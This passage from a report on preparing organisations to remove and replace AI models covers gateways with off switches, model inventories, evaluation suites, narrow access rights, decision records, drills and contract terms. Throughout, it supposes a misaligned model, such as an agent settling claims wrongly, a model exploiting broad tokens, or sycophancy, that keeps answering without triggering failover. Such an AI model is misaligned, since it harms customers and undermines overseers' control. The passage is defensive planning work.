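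Several providers can also fail together. In *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages*, Ticong (2026) calculated from the providers' incident records that ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all had problems at the same time for 93 minutes on 3 September. Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) reports that SpaceXAI, which develops Grok, had an outage at its Memphis computing centre and apologised to its "impacted compute partners". Nobody has confirmed a common cause, but SpaceX rents chips to both Anthropic and Google, so a company that pays two AI providers may still depend on one data centre.

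The best reason to expect a shorter wait is that computing capacity can move between companies. The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* reports that Anthropic announced higher limits when it gained the use of a cluster of more than 220,000 chips. If customers abandoned one provider, its rivals could rent the chips it no longer needed. The shortage also seemed to be easing by late November 2026. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that SpaceX had cut rents for smaller groups of chips by 20% to 35%, and that Anthropic was not renewing its lease on about 50,000 older chips.

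Even so, contracts take time to change. Either side can end SpaceX's leases on 90 days' notice, and a new tenant then has to install and test its models. If all of a large provider's customers have to leave, they could plausibly wait three to six months, though providers could shorten the wait by agreeing to release chips early.

### The case for shorter times

Most uses of AI are simple, and slow removals get more attention than they deserve. Most of the applications Kim studied were prompt-only and typically needed few new lines of code. Managers can avoid much of the delay Kim recorded by ordering work to start immediately. The Treasury's engineers changed coding tools within days.

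AI tools should shorten the work further. They can search code for calls to the old model, rewrite prompts and run tests overnight. They improved quickly during 2026, so measurements from early that year may overstate the time needed. A few days is a reasonable target for a simple application with a stored evaluation suite. But in Marshall's October 2026 survey, most companies that had swapped a model needed weeks of engineering, even though capable AI tools were available. AI help justifies shorter estimates for adapting and testing a replacement, but not for negotiating a contract.

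### The case for longer times

The table's typical times apply only if the organisation knows where its model is in use, and often it doesn't. After the June suspension, the law firm Greenberg Traurig warned that company systems might be sending requests to the disabled models automatically. A company that uses a model in 40 places is also more likely than the insurer to have at least one slow removal. If each removal independently had a 10% chance of exceeding its slow time, the chance of at least one doing so would be about 99%.

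Approvals can also take longer than the engineering, as they did on the Pentagon's classified networks. A bank may have to repeat its bias and security checks before it lets a new model assess customers, and the people who do those checks may have several other replacements to review. Some IT projects overrun by far more than the typical amount, so a plan that assumes every step will take its typical time is likely to be too short.

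People may dispute the evidence of misalignment. A provider might call the behaviour an ordinary fault, and a department that likes the model might demand more proof. Any argument before the decision adds to the clean-up. If the insurer's managers argue for two months while the agent settles 240 claims a day, the reviewers will have about 10,000 more claims to check, which will take another eight weeks. Suspending the agent during the argument would avoid this extra work.

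Shorter removal times are more plausible for a single known application, and an organisation that has rehearsed replacing the model can reasonably plan for less than the typical time. Across a large organisation, longer times are more plausible because extra engineers and better AI tools cannot speed up replacing the model in uses that nobody has found.

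## Ways of building in a model that keep it replaceable

How quickly an organisation can remove a model depends partly on decisions it made when it first built the model in, often without thinking about removal. A developer who types a model's name into 12 programs saves a few minutes, but somebody will have to find all 12 to replace the model. Most practices that make replacement easier take little effort if an organisation adopts them early, though each solves only part of the problem.

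### A gateway with an off switch

Routing applications' requests through a gateway can cut the time it takes to stop using a model to minutes, because one setting changes the model for all of them. ZenBusiness, which helps people set up small companies, sends all its language-model requests through a gateway maintained by its own engineers. Its paper *Mitigating LLM Outages* describes a setting called the Big Red Button, which makes the gateway ignore the model an application specifies and use another one. On 29 September 2025, requests to Google's Gemini began failing just before noon. The engineers first suspected a change of their own, then saw that Gemini was down and sent all requests to OpenAI's GPT-4o, after which the errors quickly stopped.

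GitLab's staff can make a similar change in about two to five minutes, according to the company's *AI Gateway* instructions. The usual method, releasing a new version of the gateway, takes 30 to 60 minutes.

The table follows one email through the online shop's labelling program, before and after staff throw the switch.

| Stage | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The program sends the email and its instruction to the gateway | The same |
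| 2 | The gateway looks up the model for labelling and forwards the request to model A | The gateway forwards it to model B |
| 3 | Model A answers with the single word "return" | Model B answers with a sentence about a customer returning a coat |
| 4 | The program puts the email in the returns queue | The program finds no label it recognises and sets the email aside |

The switch changes only the second stage. The program still sends a prompt written for model A and is written to read replies in model A's format, so the shop has stopped the old model but has not restored the work. A valid but wrong label from model B would be worse, because no error would appear. ZenBusiness got slower answers after its switch, and its engineers expected prompts written for Gemini to behave differently with GPT-4o.

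Many gateways can also switch models automatically, but this is little help against misalignment. Envoy AI Gateway's *Provider Fallback* says the open-source gateway moves traffic when a provider has network errors, server errors or failed health checks. Assembled's *Your LLM provider will go down, but you don’t have to* reports that automatic switching cut the company's delay from more than five minutes to a fraction of a second and kept its AI answers available 99.97% of the time. Those figures don't measure the quality of the answers. A misaligned model can answer every request promptly without triggering a switch, so a person has to decide to replace it.

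Automatic switching can bring back a model that staff have removed. If model B is overloaded, the gateway may send requests to model A again unless staff have deleted A from the list of backups. This could easily happen with GitLab's instructions, which are written for outages. Their main example moves Claude Sonnet 4.6 from Google's cloud to Amazon's, and the gateway can list the same model up to three times under different hosts. Any feature that staff leave out of the new setting also keeps its old model.

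Some applications save a model's answers and reuse them when somebody asks a similar question. tianpan.co (2026), an engineering blog, recommends this for outages and says saved answers can cover 30% to 70% of requests. After removing a misaligned model, staff also have to delete its saved answers, or users will keep receiving them.

A gateway slows requests very little. Aleinikov (2026), in *What Is an AI Gateway (LLM Gateway)?*, measured an added delay of less than 2 milliseconds for three products, though a fourth, LiteLLM, could not handle more than about 400 requests a second. Few small companies would reach that limit. The larger burden is maintaining the gateway and making sure every new application uses it.

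### Whether a gateway is enough

Gateways make models instantly replaceable at the second stage in the table, but often not at the fourth. Companies that sell gateways often suggest that their products make models fully interchangeable. For example, *Scaling Enterprise AI Starts with a Private AI Gateway* (Walsh, 2026), written for one such company, says that customers can swap models "instantly without rewriting application code".

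Kim concluded that an abstraction layer makes repairs smaller but hardly more timely. This is strong evidence that a gateway does not restore work by itself, since somebody still has to notice the problem, choose a replacement and test it. A gateway might still help an organisation stop using a model faster in an emergency, but Kim could not test this because the provider had already switched off the models in the study. VentureBeat's survey of model swaps can't show how much restoration time a gateway saves because, as Marshall notes, it did not include a question about whether respondents had one.

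It is better to add a gateway before an emergency than during one. When the developers in Kim's study added a layer as part of a migration, the median change was 164 lines in six files, compared with eight lines in two files for migrations without a layer.

### Model names in one place

An application without a gateway can still keep its model's name in a single setting, which shortens stop time and removes one small step from restoration. Few of the projects in Kim's study did this, although such a setting takes almost no work to create. As GitLab's two procedures show, staff can change a setting stored outside the program in minutes, but changing one packaged inside it requires a new release.

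Kim also suggests an automatic check that compares the model names in a program with providers' retirement lists and blocks a release if any of those models is about to be retired. An organisation could add the models it has banned to the check. This would stop a developer from bringing back a misaligned model by copying old code, but it would not catch a model used inside a supplier's product.

### An inventory that includes bought products

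An inventory records each use of a model, who is responsible for it, which keys it uses and which systems it can change. It mainly shortens stop time, and would have saved the imaginary insurer two weeks. Compiling one for bought products means asking each supplier which models it uses, including backups. Salesforce says that when the main provider behind its Agentforce product has a problem, the fastest model "wins the race to respond", so a customer who knew only the main model could miss the one that answered. A single feature may also need two entries. For example, Marshall reports that Adobe's marketing agent uses a cheap model to select background information and a larger one to work on the prompt.

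Large companies can build the inventory into their approval process. Uber's *Navigating the LLM Landscape* (2024) counted more than 60 uses of language models and described a gateway that offers both outside models and Uber's own. Security engineers review each use before it gets access, so Uber can easily record it then. But employees who find the review too slow may buy a chat assistant with a company card instead.

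Inventories go out of date, and suppliers may not know everything about their own products. In March 2026 attackers published malicious versions of LiteLLM, which many developers use as a gateway. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) warned that people might have received the malicious code inside other AI tools without installing LiteLLM themselves. A buyer who doubts a supplier's answer can test the product. Kim mentions LLMmap, a research tool that identifies the model behind an application from a few exchanges. Its result is better treated as a reason to ask the supplier again than as proof.

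### Tests with agreed pass marks

An evaluation suite shortens restoration time, because staff can start testing a replacement on the first day instead of arguing about what to test. The shop might store 300 real emails with labels that employees have checked. It could require a new model to label 97% correctly, use the exact format every time and catch all 20 emails that threaten legal action. Managers should agree on these requirements in advance, because they will be tempted to relax them when thousands of emails are waiting.

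The best evidence for keeping a stored set of test questions comes from Tursio, which could migrate much faster once it had one. The questions have to be updated as the work changes. tianpan.co puts the extra testing for a chain of backup models at 20% to 30%, but the origin of that figure is unclear. A stored set also misses problems that nobody thought to test for, as happened with sycophancy in OpenAI's GPT-4o.

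### A second provider with some live work

A second provider shortens restoration time most when it already does part of the job. If the shop receives 1,000 emails a day and sends 5% of them to another provider's model, after 20 working days it will have that model's results on about 1,000 real emails. The contract, security review and prompt for that model will also be ready. The remaining risk is that the provider lacks capacity, because a switch would multiply its share of the work by 20.

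Intercom, which sells customer-service software, does this on a large scale. Bhatt (2025), in *Fin*, describes how the company can send requests for its Fin support agent to another host of the same model or to a similar model from another developer. Only switching to a different model would help with misalignment. Intercom made such a switch on 10 June 2025, moving Fin's traffic to Anthropic's models during an OpenAI outage. Customers still had slow answers and errors for 18 minutes, according to Intercom's *Fin AI Agent degraded performance* (2025).

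Intercom keeps enough spare capacity for two to three times Fin's normal traffic and raises an urgent alert if any model has no backup. Bhatt credits that capacity to the company's account managers at the providers, whose help most small customers don't have. In the talk *Productionizing LLM Gateways*, Manuja (2026), an engineer at the communications company Twilio, also warns that a fallback needs tested capacity and compatible behaviour as well as a second contract.

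Using two providers means maintaining two sets of prompts and tests, and perhaps losing a volume discount. It also gives limited protection if both models share a fault, so the live sample should be checked for the behaviour that would cause a removal.

### Prompts, memory and documents

Organisations can replace a model faster if they keep their prompts, source documents and agents' notes in their own files, in a format that other software can read. These files also provide evidence for the clean-up after an account closes.

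Some of a provider's data cannot be used elsewhere, even when the customer has a copy. OpenAI can return a model's reasoning in encrypted form for use in the next request, but it ties that text to the customer's account. In February 2026, some LiteLLM users' follow-up requests failed because their gateway sent the requests to a different OpenAI account. Another developer's model could not use the encrypted text either. An agent should therefore also record its progress in ordinary words, such as which invoices it has checked and which remain.

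Keeping these parts in-house may protect much of an application's quality. On the podcast Chain of Thought, Intercom's chief AI officer, Fergal Reid, said that Fin's share of resolved conversations rose from 30% to nearly 70%, mostly because of improvements to its search and other surrounding systems rather than the main language model. But some of those systems are themselves trained models, which Intercom would also have to check.

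The organisation gives up some convenience, since a provider's built-in memory and document search are often quicker to set up. It also becomes responsible for protecting the data.

### Little fine-tuning, or retained training data

Avoiding fine-tuning shortens restoration time by removing a stage of work. An executive told VentureBeat that PayPal cut back on fine-tuning partly for this reason and partly because it takes a specialist team. PayPal had tried fine-tuning a shopping agent before customers used it, and accuracy improved but not enough.

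Other companies have good reasons to fine-tune. Upwork uses smaller tuned models for repetitive, well-defined jobs, such as matching freelancers to work, and larger models for open-ended tasks. Intercom was spending $250,000 a month on a GPT model to write summaries, and saved almost all of that by fine-tuning a small open model from Alibaba's Qwen family. The saving, nearly $3 million a year, would pay for a good deal of retraining.

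A company that may need to retrain a model should keep the training examples, the settings and a record of who or what wrote each example. If a model later found to be misaligned wrote a third of the examples, staff can remove that third and retrain on the rest. Without the record, they would have to distrust the whole set.

### Narrow access rights

An agent with few access rights is faster to stop and leaves fewer places to check. LiteLLM's second compromise of 2026 shows the risk of broad access. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026) explains that the company ran an experimental platform for agents that proposed changes to its code. The agents needed permission to make proposals, but somebody had given the platform a token (a kind of password) from the account that owned all the company's code.

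In May an employee accidentally published the platform's master key. The company removed the file but never cancelled the key. An attacker used it on 10 October to take the owner's token, and on 21 October released a version of LiteLLM that stole its users' passwords. The attacker was a person or group, but a misaligned agent with that token could have reached the same systems. LiteLLM then had to cancel all its tokens for internal systems and suppliers, which is the kind of clean-up that narrow rights avoid.

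Narrow permissions slow work down because an agent stops whenever it reaches a task it isn't allowed to do, so staff are tempted to widen the permissions. Earlier that week, LiteLLM had relaxed its rules for approving releases so that it could publish fixes faster. Jensen and Wang note that the owner's token would have let the attacker remove those rules anyway.

### A record of which model produced what

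Clean-up takes much less time if each decision is stored with the name and version of the model that made it. This matters most when a gateway divides work between models. Intercom, for example, sends some requests to whichever host is fastest. If a company split its refund decisions equally between two models without recording which model made each one, and one model turned out to be misaligned, the company would have to recheck all the decisions instead of half.

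The record should also identify the prompt and the customer file or payment that the answer changed. Storage costs little, but logs can create a security risk. In March 2026 LiteLLM found that some of its logs could contain customers' keys in readable form. An organisation should therefore keep passwords out of the record and limit who can read it.

### A rehearsed manual fallback

If staff can do a model's work manually, an organisation can switch the model off before it has a replacement. Bhatt writes that Fin resolves up to 70% of customers' conversations and that an outage can overwhelm their support teams. A team sized for the other 30% would have more than three times its usual work during an outage. Switching the model off for an afternoon would show the manager whether the team could cope, which a written procedure would not.

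The team could practise working without the model for an afternoon each quarter, count the cases it finishes and note which ones it can't do. This reduces output somewhat but maintains skills that may otherwise fade. The exercise fails if it is too easy, for instance if managers choose a quiet Friday and warn everybody a week ahead.

### Contract terms on notice and substitution

Contracts matter most for bought products, where only the supplier can make some of the changes. A useful contract would require the supplier to name its models and backups, report suspected misalignment within a day or two, and turn off the AI feature on request while the rest of the product keeps working. It would also forbid the supplier from replacing the model without the customer's consent and let the customer export its logs. These terms could shorten each of the three times.

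Nobody seems to have measured how much these measures help. Banks and some other companies are legally required to plan how they would leave a provider, but a small customer usually has to accept standard terms. It can still prefer products that let its own administrator turn off the AI feature. No contract can make a provider report a problem it has not noticed, and compensation does not replace the work the model was doing, such as answering customers' emails.

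### Results from drills

Published drills mostly test outages. PulseAugur's *Buildkite tests LLM fallback resilience with simulated OpenAI outages* describes how an engineer at Buildkite, whose software helps developers test their code, simulated failures of OpenAI's service to see whether a tool that summarises errors would switch to Claude Haiku 4.5. The first tests exposed problems with retry limits and slow responses. After the engineer adjusted the gateway that routes requests to the models, the summaries continued without interruption.

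As of August 2025, Intercom had not run planned outages, because real ones were frequent enough to test its systems. Bhatt expected to need planned outages as providers became more reliable, since a fault in the switching might otherwise go unnoticed during brief failures.

LiteLLM learned of its malicious October release shortly before 6am and froze one set of files by 6:23. The other set stayed up until 7:20, partly because staff had to wake the people with access. An organisation with an off switch should make sure that at least two people can use it and that one of them can be reached at night.

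No organisation appears to have published results from a drill that treated a model as misaligned. Such a drill would need to go further than Buildkite's. Staff could block a model without warning, starting in a test environment, and measure how long requests to it continue, how well the replacement scores and how many applications fail without showing an error. They should also pick a day from the previous month and try to list every record the model changed that day, because the other measurements would reveal little about clean-up time.

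### The case against replaceability

All this preparation costs money for an event that may never happen. A company that uses a model to draft newsletters can switch to another in an afternoon, so a second contract and a quarterly rehearsal would be a waste.

Designing for any model can also mean giving up features that only one provider offers. Anthropic, for example, can store the repeated part of a long prompt and charge less for it. For six days in July 2026, a fault in LiteLLM broke this storage for people using Anthropic's coding tool through Amazon's cloud. Customers who reported the fault were spending two to three times as much per day on the same work, although every answer was correct.

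A stronger objection is that a specialised model may perform better. Fin advertises that its specialised model resolves 15% more conversations than Claude Sonnet 5 and makes things up 37% less often. These are marketing figures, but even half that advantage would be worth a lot to a company that handles millions of conversations. The objection weakens if the company also keeps a general model tested as a backup, because it can then use the specialised model day to day and accept worse performance for a few weeks if that model has to be removed.

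The gateway itself can also fail. outages.live's *Portkey* (2026) records a major outage at Portkey, a gateway vendor, on 26 November 2026, with no stated cause or workaround. Cloudflare's *AI Gateway* (2026) records elevated errors for Gemini 4 models on the company's gateway the same day. In September a customer's LiteLLM servers had repeatedly run out of memory while its model provider was failing and a supporting database was unreachable, a time when a company would want its gateway to work. In February LiteLLM had rejected some customers' requests to newly added Anthropic models for about three hours, which could have blocked an emergency switch to one of those models.

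A compromised gateway is more serious than a broken one because it often holds the keys to every provider a company uses. Martin (2026), in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*, reports that people downloaded the malicious October release of LiteLLM about 49,000 times, and that the attacker was trying stolen cloud passwords within about four and a half hours. No affected organisation had publicly confirmed a breach by then. The March attack affected more than 2,500 organisations, according to a summary in the OECD's *LiteLLM AI Supply Chain Attack Exposes 2,500+ Organizations Worldwide* (2026).

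These failures justify some precautions but not giving up on gateways. The malicious releases in both attacks were gone within hours, so a company that waited a few days before installing ordinary updates would have avoided them. A company should also know how to cut off each provider directly, by revoking keys in its account with that provider, so that it can still stop a model if the gateway is down.

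### Where a small organisation should start

A business with 30 employees and a handful of AI applications cannot take every measure at once, so it should start with those that limit harm or that will be impossible later. It should put off expensive purchases until it has a reason to make them.

1. **List every use and name two people who can order a stop.** This may take only a day or two, and none of the other measures protects a use that nobody knows about. Asking suppliers about their models belongs here too.
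2. **Narrow the agents' access rights and start keeping records.** An agent that can spend money should come first. Nobody can recreate a missing record afterwards, so every month of delay adds a month of work that would be hard to check.
3. **Move model names, prompts and notes into files the business controls.** A developer can often do this in a few hours per application, and it makes the later steps easier.
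4. **Rehearse the most important job without a model.** If the staff can manage for several weeks, the business can afford a slow replacement. If they can't, the next two steps become urgent.
5. **Write tests for that job and agree on the pass marks.** Fifty well-chosen cases are enough to begin with, though they will not detect rare misbehaviour.
6. **Open an account with a second provider and run the tests on its model.** Regular live work can wait unless customers would notice a day's interruption.
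7. **Ask for better contract terms at each renewal.** The business has the most bargaining power then, and a supplier that refuses to name its models has at least given a reason to look elsewhere.
8. **Add a gateway when there are too many applications to switch off by hand.** With three applications, somebody can revoke three keys in ten minutes. With 30, the gateway is worth the extra maintenance and risk.

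A business should have working tests and a safe place to store the training data before it fine-tunes a model. Without them, it would have no reliable way to rebuild the model or tell whether the rebuilt one was better.
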